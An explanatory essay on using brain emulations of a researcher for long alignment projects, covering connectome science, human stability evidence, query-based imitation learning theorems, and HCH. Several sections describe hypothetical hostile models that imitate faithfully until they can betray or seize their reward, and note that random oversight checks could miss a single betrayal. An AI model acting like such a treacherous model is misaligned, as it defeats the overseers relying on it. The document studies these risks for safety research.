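Real brain emulation would replace guesses about Joe's brain with a map of it. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, or *connectomes*, for a small worm and for several fruit flies. In mice, they have reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest comparable piece of human brain is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them when the data was released. Zanichelli and colleagues report that an expert needed over 3.5 hours to correct the reconstruction of each neuron. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 150 million working years.

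Machines now do much of this correction, and estimates of the cost and time needed have fallen quickly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, which estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the project would take up to 17 years. According to the essay, about five years and $100 million could now be enough, thanks to better AI tracing, a way of swelling tissue so that ordinary microscopes can show its fine detail, and coloured labels that tell neurons apart. The essay also describes it as plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, though not for decades.

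An emulation also needs more than the brain's wiring. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best recordings, from larval zebrafish, cover about 80% of the brain and are usually too slow to detect individual spikes.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted millions of views with a video of a virtual fruit fly that finds food, stops to groom itself, and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections that exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. A handful of output neurons set the fly's direction and speed, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those signals into leg movements, so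 part of what looks like an emulated fly is an imitation learner.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that a body like this can make almost any signal, even random noise, look like fly behaviour. The foundation, which works on standards for brain emulation, would test whether the model's neurons fire in the patterns of a living fly, above all when the fly isn't doing a task. It would also ask whether the model carries the memories of one individual fly, since otherwise it only models flies in general. The same question applies to Joe's copy, which may finish his work for reasons that have nothing to do with him.

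In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a bigger map, made by HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. According to La Nación's *Crearon la versión digital del cerebro de una mosca*, it contains more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. Within days, programmers were using versions of it to play the video game Doom and trade cryptocurrency.

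Patrick Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, examined some of these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). He found that most of those whose code he could find don't run a full loop from the senses to movement, and that some owe their success to extra training on top of the map. The map shows how many connections join two neurons, but not how strong or slow each connection is, or how each neuron behaves electrically. He adds that flies are unusually suitable for this work because their wiring is similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what they do. Much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning, and the laboratory wants to copy exactly what Joe has learned.

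According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That would be very fast, since nobody has a complete mouse connectome.

An emulation can also match the evidence but have the wrong mechanism. Researchers at the Allen Institute built a model of mouse visual cortex with about 52,000 neurons and tuned it until its firing rates matched recordings. A later study found that the model got the flow of electrical current through the tissue wrong, and the modellers had to adjust connection strengths and add feedback from other areas. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that different settings can produce similar activity, and that passive recordings often aren't enough to distinguish them. This is the same problem as with models A and B, but it is easier to tackle in brains, because experimenters can switch particular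 neurons on or off and see which model predicts the result. They can do this in worms and fish, but hardly at all in living people.

### Changes too slow to record

Eon Systems lists features that its fly model mostly lacks, including learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. These omissions hardly matter when simulating a minute of looking for food, but they might matter more than anything the model contains when simulating a century of research.

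A process that approaches its final state with a time constant of 30 years completes 63% of its course in that time. It completes 15% in five years but only 0.0004% in an hour, so no test of an hour's work would reveal that it was missing. A process with a time constant of 300 years completes less than 2% in five years and 23% in an 80-year life, so nobody has ever seen where it leads. Joe's brain may contain such processes, and we could not learn their final states from any recording of a human life.

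Several of the slow processes that change a brain are already known. After an experience, the brain reorganises the memory for days to years, which neuroscientists call consolidation. Hormone levels shift over decades, and tissue ages. An emulation of Joe that left out all of these could still imitate him very well for an afternoon. After fifty subjective years, though, a small fault in consolidation would have determined which parts of his life he remembers. The available recordings are too short to help. In every species Zanichelli and colleagues examined, the longest are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life.

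Some slow processes in the brain correct errors, for example by keeping a neuron's average activity within a normal range. An emulation that includes these processes may correct many small faults before they do any damage. But the laboratory would need to know which faults the brain can repair, and it could learn this only by waiting or by experimenting on animals that live for a few years.

A complete emulation of Joe's brain and body would grow old and die at about 90, so the laboratory would have to change the mechanism it copied to get a thousand-year-old Joe. It might prevent cells from dying, keep his blood vessels clear, or hold his hormones at the levels of a 40-year-old. Each of these choices could produce a different old man, and there is no real thousand-year-old brain to compare any of them with. Copying the mechanism therefore narrows the range of possible Joes, but the laboratory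 still has to choose among them.

### Would a perfect copy hold up?

Suppose the laboratory chooses well and Joe's emulated brain works perfectly, without decaying. We can look at how people change over long periods and under conditions a bit like his, but the evidence covers only a small part of the centuries he would work.

Adults change little over a few years. In *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age*, Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 long-term studies to see whether people who score higher than others on a trait still do about seven years later. The correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.64 at age 30 and levelled off at about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. This supports Wyeth's view that adults are much more stable than children.

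Personality seems much less stable over a lifetime. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed up Scottish pupils whose teachers had rated them in 1950 on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves, and someone who knew them well rated them too. The simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of the six characteristics. A more complex analysis that allowed for differences between raters found some stability in how steady people's moods were. Fourteen is young, and teachers don't see what friends see, so the study probably overstates how much an adult like Joe would change.

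Even good data covering decades don't settle how much a person would change over centuries. Suppose that, after correcting for measurement error, a trait correlates at 0.9 with itself ten years later. If each decade's changes build on the last, the correlation is 0.9⁴ = 0.66 after forty years and about 0.00003 after a thousand, when almost none of the original difference between people is left. Suppose instead that 40% of the variation is permanent and the rest fades. With the same 0.9 after ten years, the correlation is 0.69 after forty years and 0.40 after a thousand. A study of a few hundred people couldn't reliably tell 0.66 from 0.69, so it couldn't reliably show whether any of Joe's character would be permanent.

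The copy's isolation is a separate worry. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men lived in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days, with delayed messages for part of the time. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission to Mars* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of weekly tests on the crew. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. Two others accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported, while two showed hardly any problems. The crew also reported conflict with mission control about five times as often as conflict with each other, which is a bad sign for a laboratory that has to supervise a copy from outside.

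Studies of Antarctic winters found similar results in more people. *Psychological effects of polar expeditions* (Palinkas and Suedfeld, 2008) reviews the research and estimates that about 5% of those who winter there develop a diagnosable psychiatric disorder, while many benefit from the experience. *Brain Changes in Response to Long Antarctic Expeditions* (Stahn, Gunga and colleagues, 2019) reports brain scans of nine people before and after 14 months at a German station. A part of the hippocampus that is important for forming new memories had shrunk by about 7% on average.

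These people were screened volunteers who knew when they would go home. With only six or nine of them, chance could also explain much of what was found. For Joe, the differences between the Mars-500 crew members may be the most useful finding, because they suggest the laboratory could choose someone who copes well, though it would have only months of evidence to go on.

| Evidence | People | Longest span | How many times longer 1,000 years is |
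|---|---|---|---|
| Longest documented human life | 1 | 122 years | 8 |
| Personality from age 14 to 77 | 174 | 63 years | 16 |
| Mars-500 | 6 | 520 days | 700 |
| Antarctic brain scans | 9 | 14 months | 860 |

Joe's memory probably wouldn't run out of room. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) used laboratory tests of reading and recognition to estimate that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. At that rate, a thousand years would take about 14 billion. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol et al., 2015) measured connections between neurons in a rat's hippocampus and concluded that each could store about 4.7 bits. The human neocortex has around 164 trillion connections, so at that rate it could hold about 770 trillion bits, over 50,000 times what Joe would need. Much of that capacity must already be in use for things other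 than memories, and Landauer's figure extrapolates a long way from short tests, but the margin is large enough that Joe would have room to spare even if both estimates were badly wrong.

Even if Joe's brain had room for centuries of memories, he might be unable to recall many of them. People forget most of what happens to them long before their brains are full, partly because similar memories interfere with each other. At 1,040, Joe might remember his first forty years about as well as most of us remember being four. He might know that he agreed to this project but not remember what it meant to him.

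In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by brain emulations, the economist Robin Hanson argues that emulated minds would become less flexible and more fragile with subjective age, even without any decay. He compares them to large computer programs, which get harder to adapt the more their programmers have changed them. He therefore expects employers to retire old emulations and replace them with copies of younger ones.

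This is an argument from analogy, and it could be wrong. Old people may be less flexible because their brain tissue has decayed, in which case a brain that didn't decay would avoid the problem. Or they may be less flexible because decades of habits and commitments are hard to undo, in which case better hardware wouldn't help. These explanations are hard to separate in humans because age and experience always increase together. An emulation without biological ageing would be the first chance to separate them.

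### Turning out well

Suppose that in year 400 the copy gives up alignment research to work on pure mathematics. The laboratory needs to define a good copy before it can decide whether something has gone wrong, and it could do so in at least three ways.

The change in the copy could be judged by accuracy, in which case the copy has gone wrong only if Joe's own brain, kept alive in the same surroundings, would have stuck with alignment. It could also be judged by whether the original Joe, at 40, would endorse the change if he understood the reasons for it, or by whether the change is good for other people, or at least not bad for them.

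These standards can conflict. Joe might be appalled by the prediction that he would lose interest in everyone's safety, yet it might be accurate. A commenter on Wyeth's essay described a chief executive he had met, who was charming and seemed to place no moral value on other people. A perfect copy of this man would be accurate, and the man might well approve of everything it did, but nobody else should want it to have power. Wyeth answers that he would copy more than ten people, and that the decent ones could band together against the others, as people do now. This might work, but only if most of the copies stay decent.

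Wyeth's own claims about copies concern only the person copied. He is confident of *weak upload sufficiency*, the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. *Strong upload sufficiency* is the claim that the two can be almost perfectly aligned, even to the point where the emulation acts purely on what the original wanted before the copying. He thinks this is roughly true of some people but not of others.

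He doesn't expect the strong version to last. The original person changes too, so to serve her perfectly, the emulation would have to keep studying her to know what she wants. He suspects that in most cases the alignment eventually breaks down, leaving an emulation that cares about her a little, or perhaps not at all. Joe and his copy would diverge quickly, because a copy running at 100 times human speed experiences a century for each year Joe lives.

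One commenter suggested a system that keeps learning about the living person and derives its model of her from its wider model of the world, so it could follow her as she changes. Wyeth thought this technically harder than pure imitation, although he could imagine needing something like it once a copy starts to work in the world. This approach would also give up much of what the laboratory wanted from a long run, because a copy that the laboratory keeps updating to match the living Joe never becomes somebody with 500 years of experience.

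The plan includes some drift, and the laboratory has to decide which kinds it would welcome. Wyeth says he wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, so he presumably doesn't expect to stay the same. He claims that people usually endorse such changes, but one commenter was unconvinced. The commenter guessed that about 70% of the effect comes from judging the past by our present values and 20% from rationalisation, and that only 10% would remain if we could ask our past selves. For example, the commenter said that Wyeth at four would have wanted the adult Wyeth to spend his money on sweets and toys. Wyeth replied that at that age he had wanted to play with swords, and still did.

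Some evidence supports the commenter's doubts. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people between 18 and 68. At every age, people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older said they had changed over the last ten. If Joe signs up at 40 because he is sure his values have settled, he is probably underestimating how much they will change.

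Still, the original's disapproval doesn't show that the copy has got worse. Suppose a decent man from 1700 who thinks slavery is natural lives until today and changes his mind. His younger self might have found some of his new opinions shocking, but we would say he had grown. Joe at 40 surely has beliefs that he should give up too. He changes his mind when he hears a good argument, so a copy that kept all his beliefs for a thousand years would be a poor copy of him. Some of what the copy learns may also be impossible to explain to Joe at 40, for the same reason that he couldn't use his own notebooks from twenty years later.

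The laboratory might judge a change in the copy by how it came about. Giving up a belief after meeting evidence and hearing objections looks like growth, while giving one up after thirty years alone looks more like the gradual narrowing of the self-talking language models described earlier. This is a reasonable test for any single change, but it is weaker over a long run. Joe at 50 might approve of every change since he was 40, Joe at 60 might approve of every change since he was 50, and so on for a hundred steps. Even if each step looked like growth, Joe at 40 could have good reason to be horrified by the man at the end.

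## Asking the living person when the imitator is unsure

A copy running at 100 times human speed does a thousand years of work in ten calendar years, and the real Joe should still be alive at the end. The laboratory can therefore let the copy make *queries*, which are requests for Joe to choose the next action. Roboticists have long used this idea to keep a learner's small errors from growing with the length of a run.

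### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

The best-known method is DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. With Joe as the demonstrator, it would work like this:

1. The laboratory trains a first copy on Joe's record.
2. The copy acts by itself for a complete run and gets into situations that Joe never met.
3. Joe goes through those situations and notes what he would have done in each.
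4. The laboratory adds his answers to all the earlier data, trains a new copy on everything, and goes back to step 2.

After the last round, the laboratory keeps whichever copy did best in testing.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track that floats in space. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The plain clone often got stuck right against an obstacle. The DAgger clones also got stuck at first, but the planning program then gave them the correct action for that situation, and they learned to get free.

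The extra cost of the best DAgger copy is at most uTε plus a constant. This is the linear bound from earlier, and it still depends on Joe being able to repair any single slip quickly, which keeps u small. But ε is now the error rate of the best single rule the model can represent, measured on the situations the successive copies reached.

But the guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, and every round includes a complete run. For a thousand-year run with u = 1, Joe would have to label every decision in about 350 million runs of 1,000 years each. DAgger is better suited to short tasks that a laboratory can repeat as often as it likes, such as a lap of a racetrack.

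Queries don't always help, even when runs are short. Foster and colleagues give DAgger's bound for a non-random demonstrator as about μ × T × ln M / n, where μ is their version of u, and M and n again count the possible rules and the complete runs. If the same rule applies throughout, cloning with the logarithmic loss achieves T × ln M / n from recordings alone. They prove that no method with queries can improve on that bound without further assumptions about the possible rules. This comparison assumes recordings as long as the run. Joe's laboratory doesn't have those, so it still needs queries for situations outside the record.

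Labelling everything is also exhausting. *ASkDAgger* (2025) points out that DAgger needs continuous input from the teacher and lets a half-trained learner act, which can be unsafe. Later methods ask the teacher less often. ThriftyDAgger, described in *Physical AI*, asks when several trained copies disagree about what to do, or when the learner seems unlikely to finish the task. But according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), people still find it hard to give good corrections when control keeps switching between them and the machine. *ASkDAgger* has an uncertain learner show the teacher its planned action, and Joe might well find it quicker to approve a plan than to make one.

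### Acting only when the models agree

All the theory so far assumes that the world restarts after each run. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops this assumption. It gives the example of a sales representative at a software company, who can't restart a relationship with a client after a bad email. The paper's imitator acts in one continuous run and learns from the demonstrator as it goes, with no separate training phase.

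It starts with a list of possible models of Joe, each with a prior weight. At every decision it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by their current weights w₁, w₂, … and keeps the nth model if wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + … + wₙ). The number α is a small constant that the laboratory chooses, and a smaller α keeps more models.
2. It gives each action a the lowest probability that any kept model gives it:

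   P(the copy does a by itself) = min π(a | h), over all kept models π

3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The imitator queries Joe with the probability left over:

   θ(h) = 1 − the sum of the minimums over all actions

4. If it queries, Joe chooses the action, and the imitator uses his choice to update the weights by Bayes' rule.

Suppose two models of Joe are left, and he has just found a surprising result.

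| | Check the lemma | Ask a colleague | Move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| The copy by itself | 60% | 20% | 0% |

The probabilities of the actions the copy takes on its own add up to 80%, so it asks Joe the other 20% of the time. It never moves on without asking him, because under one serious model of Joe, he wouldn't move on.

As long as the true model of Joe is among those kept, the imitator never takes an action by itself more often than Joe would. A hostile model hidden in the list can't raise the lowest probability, so it can only cause unnecessary questions. The imitator updates only on Joe's choices, so rereading its own odd actions can't lead it to act like the careless researcher from the earlier example.

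The copy still imitates Joe imperfectly. If model 2 is right, Joe checks the lemma 60% of the time. The copy checks it by itself 60% of the time. It also asks Joe 20% of the time, and he checks the lemma in 60% of those cases, which adds 12 percentage points and brings the total to 72%. In general, a query probability of θ can raise the total probability of an action to at most 1 + θ times Joe's.

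### The theorems and their constants

Cohen and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is one of the models on the list, with prior weight w, and that the laboratory sets α below w, preferably by a few orders of magnitude. With A possible actions, let

s = (A / α³) × (24/w + 12)

They then prove the following:

- With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model is never dropped.
- If we cube the query probability at every decision and add up the cubes for ever, the expected total is at most s. The chance of a query must therefore shrink towards zero, although the number of queries can still grow without limit. If the chance fell as 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to only 2.6, but the queries would never stop.
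- If the true model is never dropped, the copy's own choices converge to Joe's. The KL divergence between the copy's run and Joe's grows no faster than T to the power ⅔, so the average per decision goes to zero.
- Suppose an event would have probability p if Joe acted throughout. The probability that it happens in the copy's run, with the true model never dropped, is at most

  T²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^⅓))³, where x = T²s / (27p)

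The last two results also need what Cohen and colleagues call fairness. Both the world and Joe have to respond to an action in the same way whether Joe or the copy chose it.

These are the first guarantees of their kind for a world without restarts, but the constants are enormous. In a very generous case, with two actions, a 10% prior weight on the true Joe, and α = 0.001 so that the chance of ever losing him is at most 1%, s is about 500 billion. A thousand-year run has 350 million decisions, so the theorem wouldn't rule out a query at every one of them. In the same case, the bound on rare events drops below 1 only if p is smaller than about 10^(−1.7 billion).

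Still, if Joe would never cause the event, p is zero and so is the bound. This could be valuable to a laboratory mainly worried about Joe leaking secrets, provided he would literally never leak them.

Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved, and they name two other weaknesses. No real list of models is likely to contain an exact model of a person, and nobody can offer general guidance on estimating w, which the laboratory needs to choose α.

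### Restaurants for fussy clients

In a small test, the imitator did far better than the theorems guarantee. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and tells a colleague what kind of restaurant each of three clients wants that night. She includes each of four features, such as a Michelin star, with a probability of ⅓, ⅔ or 1, depending on the client. With three clients and four features, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other set of preferences 100 times better than the client's own.

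Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator 20 times for 32,768 steps, with α = 10⁻¹⁴. A client needed a recommendation in three steps out of eight. The imitator made an average of 487 queries per run, about 4% of the steps that called for a decision, and no client left. If the models start with equal weights, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ here, so the theorem would have allowed a query at every step.

The example is about as easy as it could be, because the true model is on the list by construction, the demonstrator never changes, and every night's choice is one of the same few kinds. It still shows how cautious the method is. At step 1,000 of one run, the models still under consideration assigned probabilities between 11% and 44% to one combination of features for the second client, and the imitator used the lowest, 11%.

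A realistic list would also include models that imitate Joe perfectly until they detect a chance to do harm. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), Cohen and Christiano discussed how many queries it would take to rule them out. If each bad model errs at a different moment, the imitator may need a separate query for each, in which case the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w. Cohen thought this preposterous for ordinary models, since a single paragraph of real data would rule out at least half of them. Christiano answered that a competent hostile model would hardly ever err before it did harm. He wouldn't be surprised if the true model took 100 bits more to describe than a hostile one, which would mean something like 2¹⁰⁰ queries.

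Cohen guessed that the hostile model is the longer one, because it has to compute both what Joe would do and when to betray him. Christiano replied that a program that finds the answer indirectly can be shorter than one that computes it directly. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, suggested querying the human only when the hostile models together could change the outcome. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a non-random human and an ideal predictor, but only if the hostile models don't outweigh the true one by too much, and he thought they might.

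He also asked whether it is safe to stop and wait. A copy checking a proof can wait until Monday for Joe. But if a million copies doing important work all meet the same unfamiliar situation, they may all stop at once.

### Why staying close to the copy isn't enough

Reinforcement learning might make the copy more capable than Joe, and a laboratory could try to keep it safe by limiting how far it departs from the original imitator. Chatbot developers commonly set a similar limit when they train a language model with rewards. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that such a limit can fail just when it is needed.

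In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator might be unsure what Joe would do and give a probability of one in 1,000 to an act he would never take. A reward-seeking agent that always takes this act departs from the imitator by ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, which may be within its allowance, but its departure from Joe is infinite. Training makes the imitator give some probability to everything Joe might do, but doesn't stop it from also giving some to things he wouldn't do.

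The general proof pairs every model of Joe with a twin that acts exactly like the model until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the agent's reward as well as possible. If describing this switch takes 20 extra bits, the twin starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Data from before the event can't reduce that share, because both make the same predictions until then. Once the event happens, the agent can act like the twin for the rest of the run for a total penalty of about 14 nats (20 × ln 2), regardless of how long the run is or how much data the imitator has seen.

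More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly, and they mention that makers of self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. A very long run contains plenty of simple events that have never happened before, such as the copy's 200th birthday, which is easy to describe but unlike anything in Joe's record.

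One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student, also played by Mixtral, and the agent's reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could depart from Mixtral by at most either 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the reward program rated the silence as neutral, which was apparently better than the rating the agent was likely to get by talking. Most of the departure from Mixtral came in the first few replies, because once a conversation has been silent for a while, Mixtral predicts more silence.

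A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event certain when its probability under Mixtral is one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering with silence. With the 20-nat budget, longer conversations contained a larger share of empty replies, although the average departure per token was smaller. A small average departure per decision would therefore not be reassuring in a run lasting centuries.

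The experiment showed that an agent that is supposed to stay close to an imitator can adopt a simple, unhuman habit with little penalty. It didn't show that the best-rewarded behaviour is usually simple, which the theory also needs, and the agent wasn't nearly clever enough to wait for a new event and then seize control of its reward.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose measuring how far the agent departs from the 2022 paper's cautious imitator. As long as the true model is still in the set, that imitator never gives an action more probability than Joe does, so an agent within a given distance of it is at least as close to Joe himself. They describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". If a twin of Joe is still in the set when the copy turns 200, its predictions differ from the true model's, so the copy is likely to ask the real Joe,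 and his answer counts against the twin.

Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for anything like a language model. Several trained networks could stand in for the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same five years of data from Joe could easily make the same wrong predictions about year 500, and without any disagreement between them, the imitator wouldn't ask Joe. The method may also keep the agent from becoming much better than people, because the agent has to avoid clever acts that Joe might never think of.

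### Getting Joe up to speed

In the theorems, the demonstrator's choice can depend on the whole history h. This makes the theorems very general, but it also means that Joe has to know that history when he answers. After 500 subjective years, five calendar years have passed and Joe is 45. If the copy then asks him what he would do next, the history includes the 175 million decisions the copy has made.

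If Joe spent one second on each, he would need about 48,600 hours, or 24 working years. Meanwhile, the copy would live through another 2,400 years. He could look at less, but even modest preparation takes a long time from the copy's point of view.

| What Joe does before answering | His time | Time that passes for the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the copy's screen | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
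| Reads a month of notes | 8 hours | 33 days |
| Reads a one-page summary of each of the 500 years | 17 hours | 70 days |
| Studies a field the copy has invented | 3 years | 300 years |

The laboratory could pause the copy while Joe reads, but the pauses would cancel much of the speedup. Suppose the copy asks one question per subjective month and waits a full day for the answer. A month of work takes 7.3 hours at 100 times human speed, or 31.3 hours with the pause. The overall speed drops to about 23 times human speed, so the thousand years take 43 calendar years and Joe is 83 at the end. Even at that rate, the copy asks only once every 29,000 decisions, while the travel agency's imitator asked about once every 25.

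Asking several questions in a row would help, since Joe would need only one briefing. Cohen and colleagues mention a robot system that, once it starts asking, continues until its estimated error is well below the level that made it ask. It therefore asks more questions but interrupts people less often.

The new ideas are harder to deal with than the reading, because Joe has to learn them before he can judge the work that uses them. To keep pace, he has to learn a century of the imitator's work in each year of full-time study. If a century takes him two years, he falls another 50 subjective years behind every year, and he is soon answering questions about work he doesn't understand.

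Summaries avoid some of this, but if the copy writes them, it also decides what Joe hears about. A copy that no longer follows up on loose ends may leave them out without meaning to deceive anyone. A second copy of Joe could check the summary, or even answer the question in Joe's place within seconds. However, the theorems require answers from the demonstrator, and the laboratory would be relying on one imitator to correct another.

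Joe may also judge the copy's work unfairly. He remembers which decisions he made and knows that a machine made the others, so he might defend an approach he chose last spring but criticise the same approach if the copy had chosen it. His answers will also depend on things outside the copy's history, such as a bad night's sleep or a divorce. A list of models could treat the bad nights as randomness, but a lasting change in Joe would appear in the copy's history as a change in how he responds to its work.

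### Whose judgement the copy ends up with

Even with these limits, asking Joe would fix some problems that no amount of old recordings could. If the copy builds on a false lemma and asks him about the next step, he may find the mistake. If it has become careless about checking, his answers will show that he still checks. He can also say that he wouldn't share a dangerous result, whatever reasons are in the copy's notes. In each case the copy has moved away from Joe's present judgement, and he is the best person to describe that judgement.

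Joe can do this only when the copy asks, which it does when the models in its set disagree. If every model predicts that Joe loses interest in safety after 300 years, the copy loses interest too, without asking him. The laboratory could still pick some decisions at random and show them to Joe. These checks would probably reveal a loss of interest that affects the copy's work every day, but they could easily miss a single betrayal.

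Living Joe also can't say what he would think after 500 more years of experience. Suppose the copy wants to give up a line of research because it has watched a dozen similar ones fail over two centuries, each after decades of early success. Joe is 45 and has only seen such projects succeed early on, so he says to carry on. He is honestly reporting what he would do now, but his answer may teach the copy to ignore a correct judgment.

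The laboratory might reply that this is exactly what it wants. Nobody could define a right answer for Joe at 540, but the laboratory can observe what living Joe says after reading this summary, so asking him gives the copy a definite target. However, this target differs from the one that made a long run attractive. The more closely the copy keeps to living Joe's answers, the more it becomes a fast assistant to a man in his forties who reads its reports.

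A laboratory could leave mathematics to the copy and reserve questions of safety for Joe. But in year 500, whether a result is dangerous may depend on mathematics that only the copy understands. Joe could refuse everything he can't follow, which would be safe but would throw away most of the later work. If he instead trusts the copy's explanation, his approval is only as reliable as the copy's honesty and judgement, which the queries were supposed to check.

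## Many short runs instead of one long run

Joe struggles to answer a copy that has lived 500 years longer than he has. The laboratory could avoid this by switching every copy off after one working day, so that no copy gets old or learns much that Joe doesn't know. To get a lot of work done, it would run many copies side by side, or let each copy leave notes for the next.

Suppose it runs a million copies of Joe for eight hours each. Together they work 8 million hours, or 4,000 years at 2,000 working hours a year. At 100 times human speed, each copy finishes in under five minutes, and with enough computers they can all run at once. But no copy learns for more than eight hours.

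Copying errors are also easier to limit over a day. The bound of Foster and colleagues that leaves out the length of the run counts only demonstrations as long as the run itself. Joe's five years contain no thousand-year demonstrations, but they do contain about 1,250 working days. With a million possible rules, δ = 0.05 and a payoff of at most 1 for the day, the copy's loss is at most

8 × ln(4 × 10⁷) / 1,250 ≈ 0.11

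This guarantee is modest, but the thousand-year run had none. The guarantee assumes that Joe never acts at random and that the copy's days resemble his recorded ones.

### From checking cases to founding a field

How much the laboratory loses by splitting up the work depends on the kind of work. Suppose Joe has reduced a theorem to 10,000 separate cases that would each take him about a day. A copy can check one case without remembering the other 9,999. It needs only the definitions, the statement of the theorem and a description of the case, and it returns a proof or a counterexample.

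The laboratory can give each case to three copies. If Joe misses a mistake 10% of the time because his attention lapses at random, all three copies will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if he misses it because he has never understood some piece of algebra, every copy will miss it. Someone also has to show that the 10,000 cases cover every possibility, which may be the hardest part of the proof and may be impossible to split into smaller pieces.

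People who think most problems can be split up sometimes use the example of buying a house. One copy looks into safety in a single neighbourhood, another looks into prices there, and another combines their reports. Further copies then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one is left. With 300 cities, 20 neighbourhoods in each and 12 features, that makes 72,000 small questions before the comparisons begin. This should work if the buyer knows what he wants. But someone who visited the neighbourhoods himself might realise at the fortieth that he didn't care about restaurants and wanted to live near a river.

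In a new field of research, hardly anyone knows at the start what they are looking for. Suppose Joe wants a theory of when an AI system's goals stay stable, and nobody has found the right definitions. He tries one, works with it for a month, sees that it fails in an interesting way, and tries a better one. A million copies of Joe could try a million definitions on the first morning, but these would all be definitions that Joe at 40 can think of in a day, without what he would learn from a month of working with the first one.

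Wyeth does not estimate how much capability short parallel runs would lose. A single figure would be hard to defend, since the loss is close to zero for the 10,000 cases and could be nearly total for the new field.

A short run can last longer than a day, though, for example if a copy needs a month to catch up with a subject before it can add anything.

| Length of each run | Runs in 4,000 working years | Time spent catching up | Age of the copy at the end |
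|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000,000 | All of it | 40 |
| 3 months | 16,000 | 33% | 40 |
| 1 year | 4,000 | 8% | 41 |
| 10 years | 400 | 0.8% | 50 |

Even the ten-year runs end at an age that plenty of people have reached, so the laboratory knows roughly what a 50-year-old is like. But a longer run needs a copy that can learn for longer, and it gives errors and isolation more time to do harm. If a frozen copy keeps up with Joe for three months and then falls behind, the laboratory would probably have to accept the second row.

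### A tree of Joes

Parallel copies can do more if they can ask each other for help. Christiano's best-known scheme of this kind is HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Pace quotes the original description, in which a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

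The alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained the idea behind this approach on the podcast AXRP (2021). A good answer can be modeled as the one a person would give with more time to think and more resources, and letting that person pass sub-questions to copies of themselves is one way to make the model specific.

If Joe asks ten questions, each of the ten copies asks ten more, and this continues for six levels below him, the number of people involved is

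1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111

If each copy works for eight hours, the copies in the tree do about 4,400 working years of thinking in total. The laboratory pauses each copy while it waits for answers. If every copy asks all its questions at once, the longest chain is seven working days, which takes 34 minutes at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, HCH has infinitely many levels, so a laboratory could only approximate it.

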